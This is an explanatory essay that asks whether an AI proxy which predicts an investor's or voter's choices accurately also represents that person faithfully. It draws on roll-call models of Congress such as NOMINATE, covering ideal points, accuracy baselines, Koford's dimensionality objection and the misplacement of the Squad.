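# Does an AI That Predicts a Person's Choices Well Represent That Person Faithfully?

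## Principals, proxies and what it means to represent someone

A proxy is a person or an AI system that makes choices in someone else's place. Shareholders who cannot attend a company's annual meeting have long appointed proxies to vote on their behalf, and members of a parliament do something similar for the people who elect them. In the past few years, researchers have proposed AI systems that learn what a person wants and then vote or speak for that person. The usual test of such a system is how often it makes the choice the person would have made. Whether a high score makes the system a faithful representative is a separate question, which four decades of research on predicting legislators' votes can help answer.

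Share voting comes closest to a working case. Levine notes in *The AI Will Vote the Shares* (2026) that someone with a diversified portfolio receives hundreds of requests a year to vote on director elections, non-binding social and environmental proposals, and the occasional merger. Almost none of these votes matters to the owner's finances, and one small holding almost never changes a result, so most people do not vote. Individual investors vote at a rate of about 30%, compared with roughly 77% for institutions, according to Hunter's *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (2026). When people invest through a mutual fund, the fund's manager votes the shares, usually with little idea of what the investors think.

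*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each of those investors an AI representative. Investors answer multiple-choice and open-ended questions about their views when they join and from time to time afterward. When a proposal comes up, a language model uses these answers to estimate the probability that each investor would approve it. The fund then weights each probability by the investor's share of the fund and adds up the results. If one investor holds 60% of a fund and would approve with probability 0.9, and another holds 40% and would approve with probability 0.2, the total is 0.54 plus 0.08, or 62% support. The fund can split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority.

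The paper proposes a scheme without testing it, but parts of the scheme exist. Alex Thaler told INET, an economics institute, about iconik, a service that gives investors a series of short adaptive surveys and then automatically votes their shares to match the values they express. According to ESG Dive, JPMorgan Chase's asset management arm announced in January 2026 that it would use AI for US listed companies instead of proxy advisers, the firms that sell voting recommendations.

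The use of AI proxies is further behind in elections. Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) reports that California voters had 14 ballot propositions to research in November 2026, and that some people asked a chatbot for help with their ballots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours with ChatGPT working out which candidates best represented his values. Voters still fill in the ballot themselves, and they rarely get a direct recommendation. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton audit of 160 users' accounts, found outright recommendations in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, although answers that drew on the user's earlier conversations leaned slightly towards the user's own party. AI Frontiers' *AI Will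 Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) imagines a proxy that fills in the answers it can infer from a voter's history, asks the voter about the rest and, more speculatively, casts the vote.

Suppose an investor like those Fulay and colleagues describe signs up for an AI representative. She generally supports climate proposals, except in the industry she works in. The AI votes on a hundred proposals for her. Later, without seeing its votes, she decides how she would have voted on the same hundred, and the two agree on ninety. Despite this high agreement, she might still want to know whether all ten disagreements were in her own industry, what the AI assumed she cared about, whether a week's reading would have changed her own answers, and how she could have stopped the AI.

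### Principals, proxies and predictive fidelity

A principal is the person for whom a proxy acts, such as a voter, a client, a patient or, in this case, an investor. Principals have mostly chosen their proxies from existing people or firms with their own ways of voting. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts these proxies with an AI proxy, which can be fitted to one person. At Vanguard (2026), a large fund company, investors still choose a voting policy from a menu, and more than half a million have now done so. Fulay and colleagues report that only 2% of eligible investors took part in an earlier pilot. Each policy combines positions on different issues, so an investor who chooses one for its position on climate also gets its position on executive pay.

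Predictive fidelity is how closely a proxy's choices match those the principal makes or would make. Researchers can check a proxy against votes that people have cast, and Fulay and colleagues propose to do this by collecting investors' own votes on existing proposals. When an investor never votes, the proxy has to predict what they would choose, and researchers can't check those predictions unless the investor makes the same choices themselves.

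A proxy can also match most of a person's votes without any model of their opinions. Since September 2025 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have cleared plans by Exxon Mobil, Goldman Sachs and Tesla that let small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting. Hunter notes that individuals who do vote tend to side with management, so the instruction would presumably agree with many of them on most ballots. James McRitchie, an activist investor, called the plans "blatantly one-sided" and wants instructions that follow the investor's own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. For an investor who usually backs the board, the two kinds of instruction would differ on only a few votes, but those are likely to be the ones the investor cares about.

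The most direct route to high predictive fidelity is behavioural cloning, which trains a system to reproduce recorded choices without modelling the aims behind them. The trainer collects examples of situations and what the principal did in each, then adjusts the system until it is likely to produce the recorded choices. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) applies essentially this method to written opinions. Participants in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five, each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each then read a draft consensus statement that a language model had composed from the group's opinions, and wrote a critique of it. The researchers trained language models to produce what a given participant would have written. The training target is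 only the text, though a model may pick up something of the person's aims in the process.

Jarrett and colleagues consider a proxy good if putting it in the person's seat leaves the expected value of the final decision, to everyone involved, unchanged. They prefer this standard to perfect imitation, which would require a "digital clone" that behaves exactly as the person would in every situation, down to turns of phrase that make no difference to what the group decides. But in a yes-or-no vote decided by ordinary majority, a proxy that tossed a coin for a small shareholder would meet their standard, because her vote hardly ever changes the result. Counting how many of the proxy's individual votes match the person's avoids this problem, and political scientists score their models of legislators this way.

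### Why legislatures make a good test

Legislators are better subjects for this kind of test than small investors, few of whom leave a record. Like the investors, they vote for or against a proposal. In a roll-call vote, the clerk records each member's yea or nay. Members of the US Congress answer several hundred roll calls in every session, according to Everson, Valelly and Wiseman's *NOMINATE and American Political History*, so someone who serves for ten years leaves a record of several thousand votes. Voteview's database covers every congressional roll call since 1789, according to its *About the project*.

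Legislators also give reasons for many of their votes in floor speeches, press releases and interviews, and reporters press them about the surprising ones. These explanations are not always candid, but they let an outsider compare a correct prediction with the member's stated reasons and find out what happened when a prediction failed. A company that tests a shopping assistant against purchase histories has no comparable record of its customers' reasons.

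Researchers have also been trying to predict these votes for an unusually long time. In the 1980s, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, a family of methods for estimating legislators' positions from their roll-call votes. Other researchers have since criticised it, refined it and built competing models, and models of this type classify about nine votes in ten correctly. Interest groups such as the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, issue report cards that grade members on a few votes the group cares about, and Everson and colleagues object that this selection makes Congress look more polarised than it is. NOMINATE and similar models use nearly the whole record, and NOMINATE leaves out only the roll calls on which the losing side is smaller than 2.5%. This breadth is useful here because a proxy has to deal with routine business as well as the famous fights.

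A legislator ordinarily acts as a representative, with constituents as principals. In this test, the legislator is the principal, and the model that predicts the legislator's votes is the would-be proxy. The model is judged by how well it could have stood in for the legislator in the chamber. Poole and Rosenthal built NOMINATE to study politics, not to cast votes, so treating it as a proxy is a thought experiment, though one with an unusually large amount of data behind it.

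### The ideal point

Everson and colleagues explain the idea behind these models with the defence budget. Levels of spending lie along a line, from low on the left to high on the right. A moderately hawkish legislator would most like to spend $300 billion. That spot is the legislator's ideal point, meaning his or her position in the model, and other budgets become less attractive the further they lie from it in either direction. The legislator therefore likes $200 billion less than $250 billion, and $500 billion less than $400 billion.

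Suppose two more marks show the status quo, which is current spending of $250 billion, and a bill that proposes $340 billion. The model compares only their distances from the legislator's ideal point. The bill is $40 billion away and the status quo is $50 billion away, so the model predicts a yea. If the bill proposed $360 billion instead, the model would predict a nay, even though this legislator wants to spend more than the country does now.

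Nobody can observe an ideal point directly, and most bills have no number that fixes their position on a line. Researchers therefore infer positions from yea and nay votes, placing members with similar voting records near each other. Voteview compares the result to a road map. For most of American history, one line from liberal to conservative has captured the main divisions in Congress. At times researchers have needed a second line, as with the Southern Democrats of the New Deal era, who supported liberal economic measures but opposed anti-lynching bills.

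Some votes still don't fit the model. A legislator who wants a $300 billion budget has no reason to prefer $299 billion to $301 billion, and may as well toss a coin. Everson and colleagues also imagine a legislator whose dovish niece offers dinner and a night at the opera in return for a vote for the lower budget. Knowing that the preferred budget will pass anyway, the legislator agrees. The model counts this vote as an error, although the legislator made no mistake and could explain it. A proxy working from the ideal point would have voted the other way. Whether that proxy would have failed the legislator depends on what a proxy owes the person it represents.

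### Four views of what a proxy owes

Representing a principal faithfully means acting for them as a proxy ought to. This definition is of little use without an account of what a proxy ought to do, and there are four competing accounts.

On the simplest view, a proxy represents its principal faithfully if it makes the choices the principal would have made. For example, a proxy voter only has to vote as the principal would have voted, and how it arrives at that vote doesn't matter.

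Another view is that the proxy must also get the principal's reasons right. On this view, a proxy that casts the expected vote for reasons the principal would reject matches the principal's choice but does not represent the principal.

Some people hold that a proxy must serve the principal's interests, even when the principal would choose against them out of haste or ignorance. Political theorists use the term "trustee" for a representative who uses independent judgement in this way, and "delegate" for one who does what the principal would choose.

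A final view is that the principal must have agreed to the proxy and be able to inspect, overrule or dismiss it. On this view, a system that nobody appointed does not represent a person just by voting as that person would.

Share voting already mixes these standards. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, treats it as common sense that an adviser must vote a client's shares for the client's benefit. Daly thinks AI may help with those votes, but that systems able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026). Under new SEC guidance, however, advisers to index funds and other passive strategies may stop voting, abstain, copy the proportions in which other shareholders vote, or pass the choice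 to the investors (Almazora, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, 2026). Goldman's plan relies on consent, since shareholders sign up, can change their vote on any single proposal, and can leave.

Fulay and colleagues draw on every view of representation. Their AI representative should match an investor's votes, learn the reasoning behind them, and explain each decision so that the investor can correct it. Eventually, it should also predict how the investor would vote with far more time and knowledge. Their proposed test compares predicted votes with real ones, so it measures only the first of these abilities. If more reading would have changed the investor's mind, a representative that voted on the better-informed opinion would score lower.

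## How spatial models predict votes, and how their accuracy is measured

The simplest of the four views requires only that a proxy's choices match the principal's. Spatial models of legislatures have a longer record on that test than any other method of predicting individual political choices. They start from the comparison of distances in the defence budget example and add an element of chance, because legislators sometimes vote for the more distant option for reasons that the distances don't capture.

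### From distances to probabilities

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) give a standard derivation in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*. In one dimension, let x be the legislator's ideal point, and let p and q be the positions of the proposal and the status quo. The value of an outcome to the legislator falls with the square of its distance from x, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The model then adds a random shock to each outcome's value to represent everything the dimension leaves out, such as a factory in the legislator's district or a favour owed to a colleague. The legislator votes for the outcome with the higher total value.

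Leaving the shocks aside for a moment, the proposal's advantage over the status quo is

(x − q)² − (x − p)²

When the squares are multiplied out, the x² terms cancel, and what remains can be written as

2(p − q) × (x − (p + q)/2)

The term (p + q)/2 is the midpoint between the two outcomes. Legislators on one side of it are nearer to the proposal, and legislators on the other side are nearer to the status quo. This midpoint is the motion's cutting point, α. The other factor, 2(p − q), divided by the typical size of the shocks, is β. The proposal's advantage, measured against the size of the shocks, is then β(x − α), and the probability of a yea is

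Λ(β(x − α))

Here Λ is the logistic function, Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero, 0.88 at 2 and 0.12 at −2. The logistic function follows from one assumption about how the shocks are distributed. If they follow the normal distribution instead, the result is a very similar S-shaped curve. (Clinton and colleagues write the expression as βx − α, so their α is β times the cutting point.)

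In the defence example, the status quo was $250 billion and the bill proposed $340 billion, which puts the cutting point at $295 billion. If β is 9 when the budget is measured in hundreds of billions, the legislator who wants to spend $300 billion votes yea with probability 0.61. The probability is 0.99 for a colleague who wants $350 billion and 0.02 for one who wants $250 billion. Comparing distances alone would also have predicted a yea from the first legislator, but would not have shown that the decision was close.

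The sign of β depends on the direction in which the motion would move policy, and its size depends on how sharply the vote separates left from right. When β is close to zero, the curve is almost flat, and a legislator's ideal point is little help in predicting the vote. Clinton and colleagues found that 1,007 of the 1,073 roll calls they analysed in the 106th House (1999–2000) separated members along a single line.

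Examiners use the same equation to analyse tests, where it is called an item response model. In that model, x is a student's ability, α is a question's difficulty, and β measures how well the question distinguishes strong students from weak ones. A question that strong and weak students are equally likely to answer correctly reveals nothing about ability, just as a vote to rename a post office reveals little about ideology.

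For any values of α and β, the curve either rises or falls along the whole line. The equation therefore cannot represent an ends-against-the-middle vote, in which both extremes oppose the centre, or a protest vote against a bill by someone who prefers it to the status quo.

### Estimating every position from the votes alone

The recorded votes form a table with a row for each member and a column for each roll call. For the 105th Senate (1997–98), Clinton and colleagues count 100 senators and 534 non-unanimous roll calls. A one-dimensional model of that Senate has 1,168 unknowns, one for each senator and two for each roll call, to estimate from at most 53,400 votes.

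If the ideal points were known, it would be easy to find the α and β that make the recorded votes on a motion most probable, and the ideal points would be just as easy to find if every α and β were known. Since neither set is known, the usual solution is to guess one, estimate the other from it, and keep re-estimating each from the other.

In *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, Poole and Rosenthal (1990) base their first guess at members' positions on how often each pair voted the same way. Two members who always agreed start at distance 0, two who never agreed at distance 2, and two who agreed on 90% of votes at distance 0.2. The program searches for positions that roughly reproduce these distances. It then fixes the members' positions while it estimates the roll calls, fixes the roll calls while it re-estimates the members' positions, and repeats until the positions hardly change. Clinton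 and colleagues instead use a simulation that draws many plausible sets of positions, which also shows how uncertain each member's position is.

The scale is arbitrary, because shifting, stretching or reversing the whole line changes no predictions as long as the positions of members and motions all change in the same way. Researchers therefore have to set the scale, for instance by fixing the liberal senator Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative senator Jesse Helms at +1. The program receives no party labels or bill texts.

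The votes also reveal little about the content of a motion. In the equation above, p and q appear only through their midpoint and through β, and a bill far from the status quo with large shocks can produce the same β as a nearby bill with small ones. The notes to the data release *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) tell users to treat the estimated yea and nay positions with considerable caution, but say that the line dividing the two sides is safe to use. Such a model can locate the split in the chamber without any information about what the bill would do.

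### NOMINATE's bell-shaped curve

Poole and Rosenthal's NOMINATE follows the same steps but values outcomes differently. An outcome at distance d from the ideal point is worth b × exp(−d²/8), where b sets how much distance counts relative to the shocks. This value follows a bell curve, so it falls slowly near the ideal point, steeply at moderate distances, and slowly again far away.

The squared-distance and bell-curve models differ when both options are far from what a legislator wants. *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a legislator who wants no new F-22 fighter planes and must choose between buying 1,000 and buying 998. With squared distances, the gap between the two options is 1,000² − 998², or 3,996, while the gap between 60 planes and 58 is only 236. The squared model thus implies that this legislator cares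 about 17 times as much about the first difference of two planes as about the second. Under the bell curve, both large orders are so far from what the legislator wants that the choice between them is almost random.

To find out which curve fits better, Carroll and colleagues built a model with an extra parameter that runs from 0, for squared distances, to 1, for the bell curve, and estimated its value from the votes. The estimates were very close to 1 for almost the entire history of Congress. The choice of curve made little difference to the ideal points, but it matters more for the probabilities, especially for members far from both options.

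Carroll and colleagues also let sensitivity to distance vary from one legislator to another. Members at the extremes were generally more sensitive than members near the centre, whose votes depend more on influences outside the liberal–conservative conflict. A proxy built on ideology alone would therefore tend to serve a moderate less reliably than an extremist, even if it had an equally long voting record for both. The researchers caution that the curves can describe how often members at different positions choose each option even if legislators don't have such curves in mind.

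A two-dimensional model also includes distance along the second dimension. Each motion then has a cutting line across a plane instead of a cutting point on a line, with predicted yeas on one side and predicted nays on the other.

### The record since 1789

Researchers usually score a model by counting any probability above 0.5 as a predicted yea and comparing each prediction with the recorded vote. The model's classification accuracy is the share of votes it predicts correctly.

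*Ideology, Party, and Voting in the U.S. Congress, 1959–1980* (Poole and Daniels, 1985) estimated members' positions from 190,000 ratings by interest groups, then fitted each roll call to those positions. About 86% of the voting in those 22 years was consistent with a single dimension. Poole and Rosenthal later analyzed more than ten million individual choices from every Congress between 1789 and 1985. Their model used two dimensions and allowed members' positions to shift steadily in one direction over their careers. It correctly classified 85.2% of House votes and 84.5% of Senate votes. On close roll calls, where the losing side had at least 40% of the vote, it correctly classified about 84% of votes in both chambers.

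The fit varies considerably between periods. In the House of 1851–52, when the Whig party was breaking up over slavery, a one-dimensional model correctly classified only 70.2% of votes, and a four-dimensional model only 78%. In the House of 1981–82, a one-dimensional model correctly classified 84.1%. Clinton and colleagues' one-dimensional model correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 votes in the House of 1999–2000.

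The largest count comes from optimal classification, a method that drops the probabilities and looks for the arrangement of members and cutting lines that produces the fewest errors. Voteview's *Optimal Classification Scores* (2015) cover the 1st through the 113th Congress (2013–2014). In two dimensions, the method correctly classified 13,814,903 of 15,698,103 choices (88.0%). Over the same period, the 2015 release of DW-NOMINATE, a later member of the NOMINATE family, correctly classified 87.8% of House votes and 86.1% of Senate votes. Carroll and colleagues add that the last few Congresses in that release are nearly one-dimensional, with 90% or more of votes classified correctly.

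These overall figures are more than a decade old. Lewis, Poole and colleagues update the Voteview database live as Congress votes (*Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data*, 2026), but their download page lists members' scores without an overall accuracy figure.

Accuracy counts every wrong prediction equally, however low a probability the model gave to the member's actual choice. Poole and Rosenthal therefore also report the geometric mean probability, a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to members' actual votes. Suppose two models each predict nine of ten votes correctly, giving the correct side a probability of 0.9 each time. On the tenth vote, one gives the member's actual choice a probability of 0.45 and the other gives it 0.1. Both are 90% accurate, but their geometric means are 0.84 and 0.72. By this measure, as Poole and Rosenthal point out, a vote by Kennedy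 to confirm the conservative judge Robert Bork to the Supreme Court would have counted as a much larger error than the same vote by Sam Nunn, a moderate Democrat from Georgia.

A proxy can use the probabilities to identify predictions that are close to 50–50 and refer those decisions to the principal.

### Fitting recorded votes and forecasting new ones

Nearly all the figures above describe votes that the model had already been fitted to, so overfitting could inflate them. Overfitting occurs when a model with enough adjustable numbers reproduces accidents in its data. The risk is modest here, because Poole and Rosenthal's basic two-dimensional model has about 304,000 parameters for its ten million choices. When they ran an earlier, one-dimensional version of NOMINATE on votes generated by coin tosses, they found almost no structure, with a geometric mean probability of 0.507, against 0.5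 for pure guessing.

A bigger problem with using the model as a proxy is that it estimates each motion's cutting point from the votes on that motion. Once 434 members of the House have voted, the 435th member's vote is fairly easy to predict. Before anyone has voted, the model has an ideal point for every member but no estimate of where the motion divides them. Poole and Rosenthal acknowledge that their model cannot explain why the Senate rejected Bork after unanimously confirming Antonin Scalia, who was perhaps equally conservative.

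Poole and Rosenthal show how to forecast a vote once some information about the motion is available. For the October 1987 vote on Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, they used senators' positions estimated only from votes cast in 1985. The five most liberal members of the Judiciary Committee had opposed Bork early on, and the five most conservative had supported him. When Arlen Specter, a moderate Republican, announced his opposition, the three undecided members were all more liberal than he was, so the model implied, correctly, that the committee would vote 9 to 5 against. Charles Grassley, somewhat to Specter's right, had announced his support, which put the cutting point between supporters and opponents somewhere between the two men. To forecast the full Senate vote, Poole and Rosenthal split the four senators in that gap two and two, assigned senators elected since 1985 by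 party, and predicted 59 to 41 against. The Senate rejected Bork by 58 to 42, and the forecast was right about 93 of the 100 senators.

This worked because members of Congress rarely change position. Between 1945 and 1978, House members' positions in one Congress had an average correlation of 0.95 with their positions in the next, and 0.89 with their positions four Congresses later. One exception was Senator Richard Schweiker, who voted as a weak liberal until Ronald Reagan picked him as his running mate in 1976, and as a strong conservative afterward. A proxy trained on his earlier record would have kept casting liberal votes for him.

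Cross-validation is a more systematic check. Researchers hide some of the votes in the table, fit the model to the rest, and measure how well it predicts the hidden ones. *The Structure of Political Choices* (William Marble and Matthew Tyler, 2022) applied this method to politicians' votes and to the public's answers to policy questions in surveys. A model with one dimension predicted the politicians' hidden votes well, and adding dimensions helped little. For the public, the same kind of model did only modestly better than a guess that ignored who the respondent was, and adding dimensions again helped little. Most people's opinions on one issue only weakly predict their opinions on another, at least compared with politicians' opinions.

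That result limits how far accuracy in Congress can be generalized to investors or voters. Roll-call models predict nine in ten votes correctly for legislators, whose choices are unusually consistent and who work in an institution that rewards consistency. The models also fill in missing votes using colleagues' votes on the same motion. An AI representative of the kind Fulay and colleagues propose would have no votes to use on a new shareholder proposal, so it would have to work out from the text how the proposal relates to what the investor cares about. A language model can at least attempt that step, which roll-call models leave out.

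### What a guess would have scored

An accuracy of 90% is impressive on a close vote and worthless on a lopsided one. The usual correction compares the model's errors with those of a simple baseline that puts everyone on the winning side. The baseline's errors are then just the votes cast by the minority, and the proportional reduction in error is

(minority votes − model's errors) / minority votes

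Suppose a chamber divides 60 to 40 and the model gets 10 votes wrong. The baseline would get 40 wrong, so the model removes 30 of 40 errors, a reduction of 0.75. Now suppose the chamber divides 95 to 5 and the model gets 5 votes wrong. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the baseline also makes 5 errors, so the reduction is zero. With 8 errors, the model would still be 92% accurate, but the reduction would be negative.

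For a set of roll calls, researchers add up the minority votes and the errors before calculating the reduction in error. The two votes above have a total of 45 minority votes and 15 errors, so the aggregate reduction is 0.67. Averaging their separate figures would give 0.375, because the lopsided vote would count as much as the close one. Lopsided votes also provide little information about members' positions, and *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (2025) drops them from the 118th House (2023–24), which leaves 1,225 roll calls.

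Voteview reports an aggregate reduction in error of 0.64 for its 15.7 million choices. Since the model made 1.88 million errors, the baseline must have made about 5.25 million. Guessing that everyone voted with the winning side would therefore have gotten about two choices in three right, and the model removed a little under two thirds of the remaining errors.

The two measures can diverge sharply. Poole, Lewis and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, analyse the Senate of 1967–68, where one dimension classified 80.5% of votes correctly but the reduction in error was only 0.35. Adding a second dimension raised accuracy by less than four percentage points, while the reduction in error rose to 0.48. On 49 agriculture votes in the House of 1977–78, Poole and Rosenthal's one-dimensional model was right about three quarters of the time but removed only about a fifth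 of the baseline's errors. Its accuracy across the other subjects was 83%. Farm votes were a small part of the agenda, so the model's failure on them barely lowered its overall accuracy, much as errors on proposals about the investor's own industry might barely lower accuracy across a hundred proposals.

How much a spatial model improves on guessing depends on the baseline. Putting all 100 senators on the winning side of the Bork vote would have produced 42 errors. Poole and Rosenthal's forecast made 7, a proportional reduction in error of 0.83. But only two Democrats voted for Bork and only six Republicans against him, so assuming a straight party vote would have produced 8 errors. Against that baseline, the model's reduction is about 0.13. The model did explain which Republicans were likely to defect, which party labels could not, but its 93 correct predictions were due much more to party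 than to the fine detail of ideal points.

*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) faces the same issue in the European Parliament. One language model predicted 75.4% of members' votes correctly. A baseline that gave each member the most common vote of their political group in past data scored 65.3%, so the language model removed about 29% of the baseline's errors. The model did worse than a second baseline, which assigned each member the majority position of their group on the vote in question. That baseline cannot forecast votes because it needs the result, but it shows how much of a legislator's behaviour can be inferred from colleagues, without any information about the individual.

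An AI that votes an investor's shares should likewise have to beat the best simple alternative. If the investor whose AI was right on 90 of 100 proposals would have sided with the board on 88 of the 100, a standing instruction to follow the board would have made 12 errors, only two more than the AI. If she would have sided with the board on only 60, the instruction would have made 40 errors, and the AI's 10 would be a considerable improvement.

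### Koford's objection

A baseline that predicts every legislator will vote with the winning side may be too easy to beat. Koford (1989) argued in *Dimensions in Congressional Voting* that a one-dimensional model will classify many votes correctly even when the votes are about something else.

Suppose legislators are spread evenly over a disc, with economic views running from left to right and regional loyalties from bottom to top. A motion divides them along a diagonal through the centre, so economics and region matter equally. A model that uses only economic views can do no better than divide the disc with a vertical line through the centre. The two lines classify members differently in two wedges, which together make up a quarter of the disc. The economic model therefore predicts 75% of the members' votes correctly, even though economics was only half of what decided them.

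Koford calculated that a one-dimensional model would correctly classify between 66% and 75% of votes even if the votes were not one-dimensional at all. When he rescaled earlier results to allow for this, the success of one dimension fell to between 25% and 50%, and second and third dimensions became important.

Poole and Rosenthal answered with a calculation of their own. If legislators were spread evenly over two equally important dimensions and voted without error, a one-dimensional model would classify 78.9% of votes correctly, close to the roughly 80% that they had found. On its face this supports Koford. But real voting is noisy, and even their two-dimensional model misplaced 16.5% of votes. With that much noise, the one-dimensional model would get 78.9% of the well-behaved votes right, plus the 21.1% of the erratic votes on which two mistakes happen to cancel:

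0.835 × 0.789 + 0.165 × 0.211 = 0.694

So if two dimensions really mattered equally, one dimension should have scored about 69%, some ten points less than it did.

They also tested each dimension separately. In the House, the first dimension alone classified 84.3% of votes correctly on average. The second alone classified 70.8%, only slightly above the 66.7% achieved by predicting that every member votes with the majority. The first dimension did better in all 99 Houses they studied. In the Senate, the second dimension did somewhat better than in the House, at 73.6%, but was still ten points below the first.

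This is good evidence that Congress does not have two equally important dimensions, but it does not restore the original impression that one dimension explains nearly all voting. If one dimension would score 69.4% anyway, a score of 80% closes only about a third of the gap between 69.4% and 100%, which is within Koford's range of 25% to 50%. The two sides disagreed less about the numbers than about how to describe them. In *On Dimensionalizing Roll Call Votes in the U.S. Congress* (Poole, Rosenthal and Koford, 1991), Koford still held that much roll-call voting "does not fit a single dimension".

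Average accuracy can hide poor predictions on a particular issue. Poole and Rosenthal found that from the early 1940s to the early 1970s, the first dimension was often almost useless for predicting House votes on civil rights. In several Congresses its reduction in error on those votes was close to zero, and in five cases adding a second dimension raised the figure by more than 0.5. Because these votes were always a small share of the total, a one-dimensional proxy for a Southern Democrat could have kept a good overall score while giving almost no indication of how the member would vote on the issue that most divided the party. Accuracy figures also cannot establish whether the main dimension reflects conviction, party discipline or the choice of what comes to a vote.

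### When some votes matter more than others

All these measures give every vote equal weight. A roll call on restoring a train service counts as much as one on going to war, both when the program estimates ideal points and when researchers score the result. Equal weighting is defensible for studying the structure of Congress, since any other weighting would depend on the researcher's own opinion of what matters, but it is much harder to defend for judging a proxy, because the principal considers some votes more important than others.

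Suppose a proxy votes correctly on 95 motions out of 100. The principal considers those 95 routine and gives each a weight of 1. The five that the proxy gets wrong concern the issue for which the principal entered politics, and each has a weight of 20. The proxy's unweighted accuracy is 95%, but its weighted accuracy is 49%, because it earned only 95 of the 195 total points. Weighting can also raise a proxy's score. If the five errors had a weight of 1 each and the 95 correct votes a weight of 20 each, the weighted accuracy would be 99.7%.

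A table of yeas and nays doesn't show how much each legislator cares about each issue. In *What Can We Learn About Congressional Politics From Dimensional Studies of Roll-Call Voting?*, Koford (1994) argues that this omission causes problems beyond distorting the scoring, because legislators who care about different issues to different degrees can gain by trading votes. A member from a farming district might support a dam in someone else's state in return for a vote on crop subsidies. The vote for the dam then reflects how much the member cares about subsidies, and it would be a mistake to model it as a view about dams. According to Koford, Poole and Rosenthal's approach suits issues of redistribution, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but fails for the many spending and regulatory questions on which members can strike bargains.

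Poole and Rosenthal found that a spatial model's errors cluster around the cutting line, among members who are about equally far from both outcomes. An error there shows that something other than distance decided the vote. The model does not measure how strongly the member felt about that other factor, so the vote may have mattered a lot to the member, even though distance alone would have left them nearly indifferent. On the Bork nomination, for example, ideology gave the senators closest to the cutting point little guidance, and they tended to announce their positions last, but they may still have had a lot at stake.

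## The votes that spatial models get wrong

A few of a spatial model's errors fall far from the cutting line, on votes the model predicted with near certainty. These errors are too rare to reduce overall accuracy much, but they can put a legislator on the wrong part of the left-right scale. The best-known case involves Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, the four Democrats known as the Squad, who entered the House in January 2019. Most observers place them on the far left of Congress because they support the Green New Deal and want to abolish ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, but standard models rank them as moderate Democrats.

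### Four progressives in the middle of their party

Lewis's *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates by NOMINATE?* ranks 58 Democrats new to the House in the 116th Congress (2019–20) from most to least liberal. Pressley comes 17th, Ocasio-Cortez 29th, Omar 33rd and Tlaib 34th, while Lauren Underwood of Illinois comes third. Lewis traces the difference to 13 roll calls on which all four members voted nay although the model gave them, on average, less than a 40% chance of doing so. Several were on spending or defence bills.

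Lewis considers roll call 413 the most important of these. It was a vote on emergency funding for the southern border, and the four were the only Democrats to vote against the bill, as did all but three Republicans. Even from positions near the middle of the party, the model gave the four only a 19% chance of voting nay, on average. At Underwood's position, it put the chance of a yea at practically 100%.

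Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's *Online Appendix* (2021) collects the reasons members gave for this vote. Both parties saw a need for humanitarian aid at the border but disagreed about how tightly to control the money. Phil Roe, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that the bill restricted the administration too much. Omar thought the restrictions were far too weak, and objected to giving more money to organisations she accused of human rights abuses. The House later took up a Senate version with far fewer restrictions, which more Republicans than Democrats supported. Speaker Nancy Pelosi had secured two concessions on the treatment of children in custody. Seven far-right Republicans voted against this version because it did not go far enough for them.

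The model has no access to any of these reasons. An earlier Voteview analysis of Ocasio-Cortez alone explains that a vote's effect on a member's estimated position depends on how unusual the vote was. When many liberals join the Republicans against a bill, NOMINATE treats the vote as one that did not divide left from right and gives it little weight. When one member leaves an otherwise united party, the vote has a large effect on that member's position. This is usually an advantage, since it lets NOMINATE identify Susan Collins as a moderate Republican. But on roll call 48, a spending bill, all the other Democrats who voted were in favour and only ten Republicans joined them, so Ocasio-Cortez's nay looked like a conservative vote. Early in the Congress, Omar and Tlaib were still among the three most liberal newcomers, but their estimated positions moved towards the centre after they joined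 her on the border votes.

Ocasio-Cortez's many votes with her party did little to move her back, because the model predicts that liberal and moderate Democrats will vote the same way on most bills. Lewis expected the four to drift left as the House held more votes that separated progressives from everyone else. Voteview has since updated the ranking with votes from the end of that Congress, but the four are still in the middle.

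### How three votes outweigh a hundred

To see why the estimate moves, suppose a Democrat casts 103 votes, all on motions with a cutting point of 0 and a β of size 4. She votes with the left on 100 of them and with the right on the other three. We can compare two possible positions for her, −2 on the far left and −1 nearer the centre.

At −2, the model gives each vote with the left a probability of Λ(8), or 0.9997, and each defection 0.0003. At −1, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018. The program selects the position that makes the whole record most probable. It does this by adding up the natural logarithms of the votes' probabilities. This sum is called the log-likelihood, and the closer it is to zero, the better the fit.

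| Position | 100 votes with the left | 3 defections | Log-likelihood | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.03 | −24.00 | −24.0 | 100 of 103 |
| −1 | −1.81 | −12.05 | −13.9 | 100 of 103 |

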